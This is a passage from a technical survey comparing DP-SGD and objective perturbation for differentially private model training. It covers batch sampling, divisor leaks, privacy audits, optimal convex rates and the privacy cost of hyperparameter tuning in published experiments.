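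Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, measured the difference for one pass over the data in 10,000 batches, with δ = 10⁻⁶. They proved only lower bounds for shuffling, so its true ε may be higher than the table shows.

| Noise multiplier z | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

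At z = 0.5, processing the records in a fixed, public order gives ε = 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no protection.

Shuffling fails because an attacker can use the other records to find the batch that contains the target record. Suppose each batch holds 100 records and every record except the target has a clipped gradient of −1. Batches without the target sum to −100. The target's batch sums to −98 if the target's gradient is +1, or to −99 if we replace the target with a blank whose gradient is zero. That batch stands out either way, so the attacker only has to decide whether its sum is higher by 2 or by 1. Poisson batches vary in size, so their sums vary even without the target and don't reveal where it is. The attacker then needs evidence strong enough to overcome the uncertainty about which of the 10,000 steps might have used the target.

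Chua and colleagues define neighbouring datasets as ones that differ in whether one record is real or blank. They use these "zero-out" neighbours because adding or removing a record would leave one of the equal-sized batches the wrong size. The sensitivity of the clipped sum is still C.

A trainer who has to shuffle can safely report the ε for a fixed order, since shuffling never makes privacy worse. Training in a fixed order for E passes is a Gaussian mechanism with μ = √E/z. For z = 4 and 100 passes, ε is about 13 at δ = 10⁻⁵, whereas the moments accountant gave 1.26 for Poisson sampling. The true ε for shuffling is below 13.

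*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to many passes, both with one shuffle at the start and with a new shuffle for each pass. At the same noise level, models trained with shuffled and Poisson batches were about equally accurate. But shuffling needs more noise to reach the same ε, and at small ε it gave less accurate models, even though the comparison favoured shuffling by using lower bounds on its privacy loss.

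They also removed the main practical objection to Poisson sampling, which is that large datasets are slow to read in random order and some hardware, such as Google's TPUs, requires every batch to have the same shape. They draw the batches in advance with a distributed data-processing system and pad each one with blank records up to a fixed maximum size. If a batch exceeds the maximum, the program drops some records at random, and the privacy analysis includes a small correction for this. With 60,000 records and q = 0.01, a batch would exceed a maximum of 768 in fewer than one step in a billion.

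Another common choice is to draw a fresh random batch of fixed size at every step. Chua and colleagues cite work by Lebeda and colleagues showing that this also gives weaker privacy than Poisson sampling.

### A divisor that depends on the data

Most programs divide the noisy sum by a batch size. The usual proof does not cover this step if one extra record changes the batch size. Wang and colleagues show that the noise level can then reveal whether the record is present.

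Suppose D has four records, D′ has five, and every record takes part in each step. Dividing by the number of records makes the noise in D′ 20% smaller than in D. An attacker could not tell which dataset was used from a single step if the model had one parameter, but with 100 parameters, the attacker sees 100 noise values and can estimate their standard deviation to within about 7%, which is usually enough to detect the difference.

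Larger datasets reduce the effect and larger models increase it. Dividing by the expected batch size qn changes the noise level by a fraction 1/n when one record joins. In the worst case, all the gradients are zero and the attacker sees pure noise at each of T steps. The divisor alone then leaks about as much as a Gaussian mechanism with

μ ≈ √(2dT)/n.

The table applies this formula to several model sizes. The two image networks have the sizes that Wang and colleagues studied.

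| | Records n | Parameters d | Steps T | μ from the divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.14 |
| Small image network | 60,000 | 26,010 | 10,000 | 0.38 |
| Larger image network | 60,000 | 1,485,217 | 10,000 | 2.9 |
| Model and dataset as large as VaultGemma's | 12.7 billion | 1 billion | 100,000 | 0.001 |

For comparison, the accounting example with z = 4 and q = 0.01 had μ = 0.25 after 10,000 steps. For the larger image network, the leak from the divisor corresponds to an ε of about 16 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but only against an attacker who sees every step. If the attacker sees only the final model, which in this worst case contains one accumulated noise vector, μ falls to 0.029.

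Wang and colleagues tested four published methods on datasets of four and five records, and in each case the measured leak from one step exceeded the standard guarantee. For 60,000 records they relied on theory. Their bound assumes the attacker knows the contents of the batch, so for q below 1 it shows only that they can prove a weaker guarantee than the one claimed. The zero-gradient case does not require this assumption, because the expected batch size changes the noise level whatever the batch contains. The leak is therefore real when the divisor is the expected batch size, even if typical data would show much less of it.

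**Dividing by a fixed public number solves the problem.** If the trainer decides beforehand to divide by 600 and the average batch size is 650, the steps are only slightly larger. A trainer who doesn't know what number to choose can use a small part of the privacy budget to get a noisy count of the records.

Wang and colleagues found that recent versions of Opacus divide by qn rounded down to a whole number. This rounding is not enough, because differential privacy has to hold for every pair of datasets that differ by one record. With q = 0.01, adding a record usually leaves the rounded number unchanged, and the standard guarantee holds for that pair. But going from 59,999 records to 60,000 raises it from 599 to 600, which changes the noise level about 100 times as much as it would without rounding.

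**Treating the dataset size as public also works, but changes the guarantee.** With zero-out neighbours, n is the same whether a record is real or blank, so qn is a public constant and the accountant's ε still applies. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* treats this guarantee as equivalent in meaning to the add-or-remove one for Poisson sampling. However, it does not protect the number of records. That is acceptable when the number is already public, but not when someone who knows all the other participants could use it to learn whether the last one took part.

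Even when n is public, the usual analysis does not cover dividing by the actual size of each batch, because that size is random and revealing it changes the probability that a particular record was in the batch. Both papers by Chua and colleagues specify dividing by the target size instead. For most published models, then, the finding is more a reason to state which neighbours the reported ε covers and to check the divisor than a reason to discard the model.

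### What an audit can find

A privacy audit runs the training program many times on two neighbouring datasets and lets an attacker guess which one it used. If α is the attacker's false positive rate and γ the false negative rate, (ε, δ)-differential privacy requires

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − α)/γ).

The auditor replaces α and γ with the upper ends of their confidence intervals. If the result exceeds the reported ε, the program violates its guarantee.

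An audit can therefore expose a mistake without anyone reading the code. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier audit of Opacus, by Cebere, Erb and colleagues, which measured an ε of about 2.5 on small datasets where the library reported 1.2, a discrepancy caused by the rounded divisor.

Passing an audit does not prove that the guarantee holds, because a better attack or a different pair of datasets might have revealed a violation. The number of runs also limits how large an ε an audit can detect. Even if the attack makes no wrong guesses in 10,000 runs on each dataset, a 95% confidence interval still allows error rates of up to 0.037%, so the audit cannot establish a lower bound on ε above 7.9.

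The auditor must test the whole program too. Many earlier audits of DP-SGD found no violation, but according to Wang and colleagues, they examined the noisy sum without the division that follows it. Wang and colleagues audited one training step on at most six records, since the computation their test requires grows quickly with the dataset. Small datasets make leaks easier to find, but the results do not show how much a full-sized run leaks.

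This kind of test can hardly detect some errors. For example, an implementation of AMP might add half the output noise it should. An ordinary solver's error will rarely point in the worst direction, and the noise in the objective hides most of the effect, so only checking the program against the proof would reveal the mistake.

### Checklist for objective perturbation

- The model is a generalised linear model with a convex, smooth loss, or a proof covers the particular loss.
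- L and β include the intercept, and the program shortens any feature vector that is too long.
- No preprocessing step uses statistics of the private data without paying for them.
- The solver meets the threshold τ in Euclidean norm before the program releases anything, and σ_out matches a sensitivity of 2τ/λ.
- If there is no output noise, the program follows Watkins and Arora's conditions exactly, including the fixed start and number of steps.
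- Nobody can recover b or the random seed.

### Checklist for DP-SGD

- The program clips each record's gradient separately, and no layer mixes records.
- The accountant assumes the same kind of batches that the program draws.
- The divisor is a fixed public number, or the guarantee states that the dataset size is public.
- The noise comes from a secure generator with protection against floating-point attacks.
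- The report gives ε and δ together with the type of neighbours, what counts as a record, and the batch sampling method.
- An audit has tested the complete update, including any averaging after the noise.

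## What accuracy and running time does theory promise on convex problems?

For smooth convex generalised linear models, DP-SGD and objective perturbation both reach the lowest error that any differentially private method can guarantee, up to constants and logarithms. DP-SGD also reaches it for other convex losses. In its original analysis, DP-SGD needed far more gradient evaluations than objective perturbation, but newer noisy-gradient methods have removed most of that difference.

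### Measuring the error

Let F₀(θ) = Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) be the total training loss without a regulariser, and let θ* minimise it. The excess empirical risk of a private model θ̂ is F₀(θ̂) − F₀(θ*), averaged over the algorithm's random noise. Most papers divide this by the number of records, n.

The excess population risk is the model's expected loss on a new record from the same source as the training data, minus the lowest expected loss that any parameters could achieve. It includes the error from learning on a limited sample, which would exist even without privacy.

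### The optimal rates

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta found the optimal empirical rates in 2014. In *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (2019), Bassily, Feldman and colleagues found the population rate for convex losses. In *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020), Feldman, Koren and Talwar then matched the lower bound for strongly convex losses.

In the table, D is the diameter of the region that contains the parameters, and λ is the minimum curvature of the total loss. The example uses n = 50,000, d = 100, ε = 1, L = D = 1 and, for the strongly convex case, λ = 50,000. The entries omit constants and logarithms, including a factor that depends on δ.

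| | Convex loss | Strongly convex loss |
|---|---|---|
| Excess training loss, total | LD√d/ε | L²d/(λε²) |
| Example, total | 10 | 0.002 |
| Example, per record | 0.0002 | 0.00000004 |
| Excess loss on a new record | LD(1/√n + √d/(nε)) | (L²/λ)(1 + d/(nε²)) |
| Example, new record | 0.0047 | 0.00002 |

The per-record rate √d/(nε) comes from the noise needed to hide one record in a sum. One record can change the sum of the gradients by a vector of length L, so each coordinate needs noise of about L/ε. The noise is independent across the d coordinates, so the whole noise vector has length about L√d/ε. Over a distance D, a gradient error of that length can change the total loss by up to LD√d/ε. Dividing by n gives an excess loss per record of LD√d/(nε).

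To prove that no private method can do better, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta use the loss −θᵀx, with θ restricted to a ball of radius 1. The best θ points in the direction of the sum of the records, and they consider datasets where this sum has length about √d/ε. A private method with a much smaller excess loss would find that direction accurately, and rescaling its answer would give a private estimate of the records' average that is more accurate than an earlier theorem allows. Because the loss is linear, and therefore smooth, assuming smoothness cannot improve the rate.

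Requiring δ = 0 raises the optimal total for convex losses from √d/ε to d/ε, or from 10 to 100 in the example. Objective perturbation with gamma noise reaches the d/ε rate for smooth losses. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta did not know how to reach it with noisy gradient descent, because running enough steps seems to require a composition theorem with positive δ.

In the example, privacy adds only 0.0002 to the excess on new data, compared with 0.0045 from the limited sample. The two become equal only when d = ε²n, which is 50,000 parameters here. Privacy also adds little in Watkins and Arora's logistic regression example, which has a million records and 10,000 features. Their bound on the regularised excess risk is 0.059, of which the privacy noise contributes only 0.0001. The sampling part of that bound has large constants, though, so the real ratio may be less extreme.

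### How both methods reach the optimal rate

For objective perturbation, the argument takes only a few lines. The gradient of the regularised objective F at θ̂ is −b. If a function has curvature of at least λ everywhere, a point with gradient −b lies at most ‖b‖²/(2λ) above the minimum. The average of ‖b‖² is dσ², and the regulariser can add at most λ‖θ*‖²/2 to the excess, so on average

F₀(θ̂) − F₀(θ*) ≤ dσ²/(2λ) + λ‖θ*‖²/2.

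The best choice is λ = σ√d/‖θ*‖, which makes the right-hand side σ√d·‖θ*‖. Since σ is proportional to L/ε, this is the optimal rate, with ‖θ*‖ in place of the diameter D. In the example with δ = 10⁻⁵ and ‖θ*‖ = 1, the earlier formula for objective perturbation gives σ of about 3.9, so the bound is 39 in total, or 0.0008 per record. The trainer doesn't know ‖θ*‖, so they have to use a public guess.

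For DP-SGD, suppose every batch contains all the records, training starts at θ = 0, and no gradient needs clipping. If the loss is smooth, a standard bound for the average of the parameters over T steps gives

F₀(θ̄) − F₀(θ*) ≤ L‖θ*‖√d/μ + nβ‖θ*‖²/(2T),

where μ is the privacy loss of the whole run. The number of steps cancels out of the privacy term. Keeping μ fixed requires a noise variance proportional to T, but averaging over T steps divides its effect by T. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, μ is 0.268 and the privacy term is 37. Both figures are upper bounds, so the difference between 37 and 39 is no reason to expect better accuracy from DP-SGD in practice.

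The two methods differ much more in their assumptions than in their bounds. DP-SGD reaches the optimal rate for any convex loss whose gradients are bounded by L, but it needs many more steps if the loss isn't smooth. Objective perturbation also requires a smooth loss and, since its proof was corrected in 2023, a generalised linear model.

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta showed that the method Chaudhuri and colleagues proposed for smoothing the corner in the support vector machine loss can leave a total excess of about √(dn)/ε. In the example, this is 0.045 per record instead of 0.0002. Chen and Chua's more recent analysis recovers the optimal rate when few records lie near a corner.

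Bassily, Feldman and colleagues proved in 2019 that objective perturbation also reaches the optimal population rate. The regulariser that privacy requires also limits how much the model depends on any one record, which keeps its loss on new data close to its training loss. Their proof relies on the 2012 privacy theorem, so the result now also requires a generalised linear model.

### How many gradient evaluations?

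Bassily, Smith and Thakurta ran DP-SGD for n² steps with one record per step. In the example, that is 2.5 billion gradient evaluations, or 50,000 passes over the data. Redberg and colleagues proved that objective perturbation needs about n log n gradient evaluations. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues had given the same count in 2019 with a different solver.

Objective perturbation can use fast solvers because it adds its noise before optimisation starts, and computing more gradients after that doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. The solvers in both papers combine new gradients from single records with stored information about the rest of the data. Their error shrinks by a constant factor about every n + nβ/λ gradient evaluations. The privacy proof of Kifer and colleagues requires λ ≥ 2β/ε, which keeps nβ/λ to at most nε/2, so the regulariser needed for privacy also makes the solver fast.

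However, the n² and n log n counts apply to different classes of problem. The n² count covers all convex losses, including those with corners. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta note that for this class, even without privacy, a method that uses only gradients needs about n² of them to make the total excess independent of n. For smooth convex losses, noisy-gradient methods were already much faster. In *Private Non-smooth Empirical Risk Minimization and Stochastic Convex Optimization in Subquadratic Steps*, Kulkarni, Lee and Liu (2021) credit a 2017 paper by Wang, Ye and Xu with near-linear running time and optimal error.

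The DP-SGD bound above approaches its limit in far fewer steps when the loss is smooth. For the logistic loss, which has β = 1/4, the bound is within 10% of its limit of 37 after about 1,700 full-batch steps. Without smoothness, the corresponding bound is L‖θ*‖√(d/μ² + n²/T), which takes about 8.6 million steps to get equally close.

Kulkarni and colleagues also reduced the count for losses with corners. They smooth the loss by averaging it over small random shifts of θ, then run an accelerated form of noisy gradient descent with larger batches. The table compares the main results, again without constants or the dependence on ε and δ.

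| | Loss | Error measured on | Gradient evaluations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bassily, Smith and Thakurta | convex | training data | n² | 2.5 billion |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | convex | training data | n^(3/2)/d^(1/8) + n²/d | 31 million |
| Redberg and colleagues (objective perturbation) | smooth generalised linear model | training data | n log n | 540,000 |
| Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (noisy gradients) | smooth convex | new data | min(n^(3/2), n^(5/2)/d) | 11 million |
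| Feldman, Koren and Talwar | smooth convex | new data | min(n, n²/d) | 50,000 |

Feldman, Koren and Talwar's two algorithms need only one pass over the data because they aim for low loss on new data, where a sampling error of 1/√n is unavoidable. One of them, Snowball-SGD, adds noise at every step and releases only the final parameters. As in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, later noise helps protect earlier records but not the last ones, so the algorithm reduces the influence of each late record by using larger batches towards the end.

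The other algorithm splits the data into separate parts. It trains on each part without noise, adds Gaussian noise to the result, and starts the next part from there. Each round roughly halves the distance to a good solution, so the early rounds can tolerate a lot of noise.

Snowball-SGD shows that adding noise to gradients doesn't have to make training slow. But it is less general than DP-SGD, because its privacy proof needs a smooth convex loss. The algorithm also has to keep the intermediate parameters secret. Feldman, Koren and Talwar show that releasing the average of these parameters can be far less private than releasing the final ones.

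The proofs require these counts, but people training models may use very different ones. Redberg and colleagues, for example, ran DP-SGD for 60 passes in their own experiments.

### When the number of parameters stops mattering

The factor √d can disappear for a generalised linear model if the parameters are unrestricted. Each record's gradient is a multiple of its feature vector, so all the gradients lie in the span of the feature vectors. The dimension of this span is the rank r of the feature matrix, which is at most min(n, d). Noise orthogonal to the span changes the parameters but not the predictions for the training records.

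*Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (Song, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) used this fact to prove that noisy gradient descent has a total excess of about L‖θ*‖√r/ε, and also proved a matching lower bound. If training clips the gradients to length C, the same result holds with C in place of L, but the excess is then measured on the clipped loss.

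For example, suppose 50,000 records have a million features each but the feature matrix has rank 100. With ε = 1 and L = ‖θ*‖ = 1, the usual rate gives an excess of 0.02 per record, and the rank-based rate gives 0.0002. At the highest possible rank, 50,000, the rank-based rate gives 0.0045.

Objective perturbation benefits in the same way. Outside the span of the features, the perturbed objective contains only the regulariser and the random linear term, so that part can be minimised separately. The earlier calculation then applies with the rank r in place of d and gives a bound of σ√r·‖θ*‖, provided the trainer has a public estimate of the rank for choosing λ. Jain and Thakurta proved in 2014 that output and objective perturbation can have an excess population risk of about 1/(ε√n), whatever the number of parameters. Song and colleagues note that this rate matches their own only when the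 rank is about n.

Restricting the parameters to a bounded region can bring back the dependence on d, even for a generalised linear model. Suppose each of a million parameters has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise vector has a length of about 10, so projecting the parameters back into a ball of radius 1 shrinks every parameter roughly tenfold, including the few that affect predictions. The 2014 lower bound shows that no private method can avoid the factor √d in general when the parameters must stay in such a region.

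### When the number of parameters grows with the data

A bound that doesn't contain d can still depend on it through ‖θ*‖. If feature vectors of length 1 spread evenly over d directions, θᵀx typically has size ‖θ‖/√d, so θ needs a length of about √d to make predictions of size 1. When the features have full rank, the excess per record is then about d/(nε) instead of √d/(nε), which raises it from 0.0002 to 0.002 in the main example.

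If d grows in proportion to n, this expression stays constant. A rate that omits constant factors then doesn't help in choosing a method, because a factor of two could decide which is better.

Dwork and colleagues calculated the errors of output perturbation, objective perturbation and noisy stochastic gradient descent much more precisely for this case. They studied logistic regression and robust linear regression, which limits the influence of outliers. For robust regression, they found that the training error of objective perturbation can resemble double descent, in which the error falls, rises and then falls again. Neither objective nor output perturbation was more accurate in every setting they studied.

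## Which method is more accurate in experiments once tuning is paid for?

For logistic regression on small datasets, which method is more accurate depends mainly on how the trainer chooses DP-SGD's learning rate. If the trainer already knows a good rate, DP-SGD is slightly more accurate than objective perturbation. If the trainer has to search for one within the privacy budget, objective perturbation is usually more accurate, especially when ε is small. The main evidence is a 2023 comparison that tuned only the learning rate. Two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions.

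### Two studies from 2019 that disagree

Iyengar and colleagues tested AMP on nine public datasets and four from Uber, which had used each of the four to train a production model. They compared AMP with private SGD, two versions of output perturbation, and private Frank-Wolfe, which builds a model by adding at most one feature per step. For each method, they trained ten models at every combination of settings on a grid and reported the combination with the best average test accuracy. They did not count this search against the privacy budget.

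They also tested an untuned version of AMP, with a gradient bound of 1 and fixed formulas for dividing the budget. They derived the formulas from two synthetic datasets, so this version needs no search on the private data. The table gives its accuracy for logistic regression on the public datasets. The budget is ε = 0.1, except for Covertype and MNIST, where a total of ε = 1 covers all the classifiers, one for each class.

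| | Features | No privacy | AMP, tuned | AMP, untuned | Private SGD, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-L | 20 | 94.9% | 83.1% | 80.6% | 81.6% |
| Adult | 104 | 84.8% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 78.5% |
| KDDCup99 | 114 | 99.1% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 98.0% |
| Covertype | 54 | 71.2% | 64.3% | 63.5% | 65.0% |
| MNIST | 784 | 91.5% | 71.9% | 70.5% | 68.6% |
| Synthetic-H | 5,000 | 95.8% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 52.8% |
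| Gisette | 5,000 | 96.6% | 62.8% | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| Real-sim | 20,958 | 93.3% | 73.1% | 71.9% | 66.3% |
| RCV1 | 47,236 | 93.5% | 64.2% | 59.9% | 55.1% |

Across all 13 datasets, tuned AMP was more accurate than private SGD on nine, less accurate on two and tied on two. With a smoothed support vector machine loss, it was more accurate on ten and less accurate on one. Private Frank-Wolfe was the most accurate on Synthetic-H, where only ten features matter.

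Leaving the hyperparameter search out of the privacy budget probably helped private SGD more than AMP, because private SGD's grid had 240 combinations, even without a regulariser, and AMP's had 80. Untuned AMP still matched tuned private SGD overall. It was more accurate on five datasets, less accurate on five and level on three.

With millions of records, the choice of method hardly affects accuracy. On the Uber datasets, which have 4 to 19 million records, tuned AMP and private SGD were within 0.6 percentage points of each other at ε = 0.1, and both were within about 2.5 points of the non-private model.

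Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reported the opposite result in *Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization*. In their experiments, adding noise to the gradients beat objective and output perturbation "by a large margin". According to Redberg and colleagues, a 2021 practitioners' guide by McKenna, Paskov and Talwar also found that DP-SGD often did better in practice.

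### Does curvature favour gradient noise?

Yu and colleagues explain their result by the curvature of the loss. Earlier error bounds for noisy gradient descent depend on the smallest curvature in any direction, which can be close to zero. Yu and colleagues argue that the average curvature is a better guide when the noise is large, because the noise pushes the parameters equally in all directions. For linear regression on the Boston Housing data, the averaged loss has a smallest curvature of 0.0034 and an average curvature of 0.34. Their bound for full-batch gradient descent contains the inverse square of the curvature, so using the average reduces it by a factor of nearly 10,000.

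They also argue that objective perturbation cannot benefit in this way, because it adds no noise during training. But a flat direction does little harm to objective perturbation either. For a quadratic loss with curvature h in some direction, the random tilt moves the minimiser by a normal amount with standard deviation σ/(h + λ). On average, this raises the training loss by

σ²h / (2(h + λ)²).

With σ = 4 and λ = 5, the increase in loss is 0.008 for h = 1,000, 0.4 for h = 5 and 0.003 for h = 0.01. In a very flat direction, the minimiser moves far but the loss hardly changes. The curvature argument therefore improves the theory of noisy gradient descent, but it does not show that objective perturbation is worse.

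### The same ε with different amounts of noise

The studies used different formulas to set the noise, so to compare them we can convert each training run into a single Gaussian release with the same total noise, measured in multiples of the gradient bound. The table does this for Adult at ε = 0.1. The last column gives the least noise that the Gaussian mechanism needs for the same guarantee.

| | Neighbours and δ | Noise | Least possible |
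|---|---|---|---|
| Iyengar and colleagues, private SGD | replace-one, 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 183 | 101 |
| Iyengar and colleagues, untuned AMP | replace-one, 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 162 | 101 |
| Yu and colleagues' formula, same guarantee | replace-one, 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 130 | 101 |
| Redberg and colleagues, DP-SGD without tuning costs | add-or-remove, 10⁻⁵ | about 34 | 31 |
| Redberg and colleagues, objective perturbation | add-or-remove, 10⁻⁵ | about 40 | 31 |

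In the study by Iyengar and colleagues, private SGD had 13% more noise than untuned AMP. Yu and colleagues' formula would have given it 20% less. This could explain part of the disagreement, though the two studies differed in other ways.

By 2023, training at ε = 0.1 required much less noise than in 2019, partly because privacy accounting had improved and partly because the guarantee itself was weaker. Less noise helped DP-SGD more. On Adult, AMP led private SGD by 79.1% to 78.5% in 2019, but in the 2023 study DP-SGD led objective perturbation by 81.6% to 81.4% when its tuning was not counted toward the privacy budget. On Synthetic-L, AMP's 1.5-point lead became a 3.8-point lead for DP-SGD.

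In 2019, Iyengar and colleagues also put AMP at a disadvantage by using β = 1 for logistic regression with feature vectors of length 1, although β = 1/4 is enough. On Adult at ε = 0.1, this raised the regularisation λ in untuned AMP from about 75 to about 300.

Private SGD may have had an unfair advantage in some runs. The formula for its noise is meant for many steps, but the grid also allowed runs of only 10 steps, with 50 records per step. On Adult at ε = 0.1, a single step of such a run already has a δ of about 8 × 10⁻⁷, a thousand times the stated value.

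Clipping bias does not explain why the 2019 and 2023 results differ. Iyengar and colleagues shortened long feature vectors before training with any of the methods in the table. Redberg and colleagues set the clipping norm to √2, the largest gradient norm possible with their data, so clipping never changed a gradient.

### Why tuning uses up the privacy budget

Suppose a trainer runs DP-SGD with ten learning rates and releases only the most accurate model. That choice depends on the private data, so it can reveal information that no single run would. For example, adding one record might change which model is most accurate.

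The simplest safe approach is to calculate the privacy loss as if the trainer had published all ten runs. Each run then needs √10 (about 3.2) times as much noise, by the composition rule for Gaussian noise.

Many papers do not count the privacy loss from tuning. Redberg and colleagues write that researchers often assume a public dataset is available for tuning or do not explain how they chose their settings. Redberg and colleagues take the term "honest" tuning from a 2022 paper by Mohapatra and colleagues and call the usual practice "dishonest".

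### Choosing the best of a random number of runs

Private selection reduces the privacy loss from tuning by making the number of training runs random. Liu and Talwar studied private selection in 2019, and Papernot and Steinke derived tighter bounds on the privacy loss in 2022.

In a simple version, the trainer starts each run by drawing the settings at random, then trains a model privately and scores it. After each run, the trainer stops with probability γ and releases the model with the best score so far. The average number of runs is 1/γ.

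Let q(y) be the probability density that a single run produces model y, together with its score, and let B(y) be the probability that a single run produces something better. Adding up over all possible numbers of runs, the density of releasing y is

γ·q(y) / (γ + (1 − γ)·B(y))².

Suppose a single run, including its score, satisfies differential privacy with ε = ε₀ and δ = 0. Adding or removing a record then changes q(y) and B(y) each by a factor of at most e^ε₀, so the squared denominator changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε₀). The whole search therefore satisfies differential privacy with ε = 3ε₀, however many runs it takes on average. With ε₀ = 0.1 and an average of 100 runs, the total is 0.3, compared with 10 by basic composition.

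The search has to stop at a random time because, with exactly k runs, a poor winner means that all k runs went badly, and one record can change the probability of that by a factor of up to e^(kε₀). If the number of runs is random, a poor winner may only mean that the search stopped early.

Even with private selection, each run can use only ε = 0.033 if the total is to stay at ε = 0.1, which requires roughly three times as much noise. Ordinary Gaussian composition requires about the same amount for ten runs, so private selection helps most when the search includes many runs.

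### What objective perturbation can tune for free

Once the trainer has drawn b, tuning AMP's solver adds no privacy loss, because the guarantee depends only on the final gradient check. But the regularisation λ and the noise scale σ determine which minimiser the trainer releases and how private it is. The trainer can choose them by a rule that does not use the data, but comparing several values of λ on the private data adds to the privacy loss, just as tuning DP-SGD does. The same applies to the gradient threshold τ and the output noise σ_out. Iyengar and colleagues used the data to tune AMP's division of the privacy budget and its gradient bound in one of their two versions, so the reported privacy loss is complete only for the untuned version.

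Watkins and Arora's method doesn't allow this freedom, because its proof requires the trainer to fix the step size and number of steps beforehand.

### The comparison with tuning included

Redberg and colleagues compared objective perturbation with two versions of DP-SGD on Adult, Synthetic-L, Synthetic-H and Gisette. They counted the privacy loss from tuning in one version of DP-SGD but not in the other. They rescaled every feature vector to length 1, used δ = 10⁻⁵ and tested nine values of ε from 0.025 to 8. They averaged each result over ten trials.

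Both versions of DP-SGD used the Adam optimiser for 60 passes over the data, with an average batch of 256 records. The version that ignored the privacy loss from tuning tried ten learning rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹. The version that accounted for this loss drew the number of rates to try from a Poisson distribution with a mean of about 15.4, which gave it a 90% chance of trying more than ten. It added enough noise for its privacy guarantee to cover the whole search under Papernot and Steinke's bounds.

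Objective perturbation used L-BFGS, a solver that estimates curvature from past gradients. Trying ten learning rates consumed none of the privacy budget. A fixed rule determined λ and σ from the privacy budget, and τ and σ_out were the same for all datasets. The table gives the test accuracies.

| | ε | DP-SGD, free tuning | Objective perturbation | DP-SGD, honest tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.1 | 81.61% | 81.37% | 78.32% |
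| Adult | 1 | 83.54% | 83.18% | 82.40% |
| Adult | 8 | 84.19% | 83.99% | 83.66% |
| Synthetic-L | 0.1 | 93.85% | 90.05% | 77.34% |
| Synthetic-L | 1 | 95.25% | 94.50% | 93.15% |
| Synthetic-L | 8 | 95.43% | 95.30% | 95.17% |

Objective perturbation was more accurate than DP-SGD in all six comparisons when tuning counted toward DP-SGD's privacy budget. At ε = 0.1, it led by 3 percentage points on Adult and nearly 13 on Synthetic-L. The gap on Adult is larger than it looks because about three quarters of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so predicting that for everyone already gives about 75% accuracy. At ε = 8, the leads were only 0.3 points on Adult and 0.1 on Synthetic-L, because there was so little noise overall that the extra noise for tuning hardly mattered.

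DP-SGD with free tuning was the most accurate method in every row. Its advantage over objective perturbation was at most 0.4 points on Adult, but 3.8 points on Synthetic-L at ε = 0.1. Objective perturbation's lead over honest DP-SGD therefore came from the privacy budget that honest DP-SGD uses for tuning. Across all four datasets, Redberg and colleagues conclude that objective perturbation can compete with honest DP-SGD and often beats it.

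The comparison has two acknowledged limits. First, it uses Rényi accounting for both methods, because the best bounds for private selection are in that form. Numerical accountants would give DP-SGD a smaller ε for the same noise, but the selection bounds that work with them are weaker. Second, it does not use a tighter analysis that exists for objective perturbation.

Second, they tuned only the learning rate. Also tuning the batch size and number of passes could make DP-SGD more accurate when the privacy budget ignores tuning, but they expect the longer search to make it less accurate when the budget includes tuning. That depends on the selection method. With the random stopping rule above, the bound of 3ε₀ does not grow with the average number of runs, so a longer search could improve accuracy if it finds much better settings.

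Two details of the experiment may have slightly affected the results. The standard proof of private selection requires every run to draw its settings in the same way, but Redberg and colleagues spaced the learning rates according to the number of runs. The proof therefore does not exactly cover their experiment, though random draws would probably give similar accuracy. A stricter solver threshold would also have required less output noise for objective perturbation and could have made it more accurate, especially at large ε, where its other noise is small.

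### Would default settings or public data close the gap?

If the trainer can choose a good learning rate without looking at the private data, DP-SGD needs only one run and uses none of its privacy budget on tuning. The column for free tuning shows roughly how accurate it could then be. Adjacent rates among the ten candidates differed by a factor of about six, so a default within a factor of two or three of the best candidate might be enough. On these two datasets, such a default would remove objective perturbation's advantage.

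A trainer could use a public dataset with similar features to choose a default learning rate. A company that has already trained models on comparable data might know which rates work. But the best rate also depends on the noise, the number of steps and the scale of the features. If the public data differ too much from the private data, the trainer may choose a poor rate and find out only after using up the privacy budget.

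Iyengar and colleagues found that AMP with default settings was at most 4.3 points less accurate than tuned AMP, with a median difference of 0.8 points. Of these defaults, only the gradient bound of 1 was based on experience with the real datasets. They did not test private SGD with defaults chosen in the same way, so their results do not show which method is better when neither is tuned.

Jarin and Eshete (2021) come closer to such a test in *DP-UTIL*. They trained logistic regression with TensorFlow Privacy on three datasets, always using Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 250 and 100 passes. For objective perturbation, they used IBM's Diffprivlib library. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost at ε = 1.

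| | Features | Objective perturbation | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 (predicting infection) | 18 | 14.5 | 12.9 |
| LendingClub (grading loans) | 166 | 36.8 | 36.0 |

DP-SGD did slightly better with these fixed settings, but both methods did badly. On the COVID-19 data, the non-private model was 66.1% accurate, while the private models reached only about 52% and 53%. On CIFAR-10, DP-SGD lost less accuracy than objective perturbation for ε above 0.1.

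The comparison also used an old form of objective perturbation. Diffprivlib follows the method of Chaudhuri and colleagues, which uses gamma noise to achieve δ = 0, while DP-SGD had a positive δ. With 166 features and ε = 1, the gamma noise vector has an average length of at least 332, compared with about 96 for Gaussian noise with the same replace-one neighbours and δ = 10⁻⁵. A modern version of objective perturbation might well have closed the small gap.

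### Product noise

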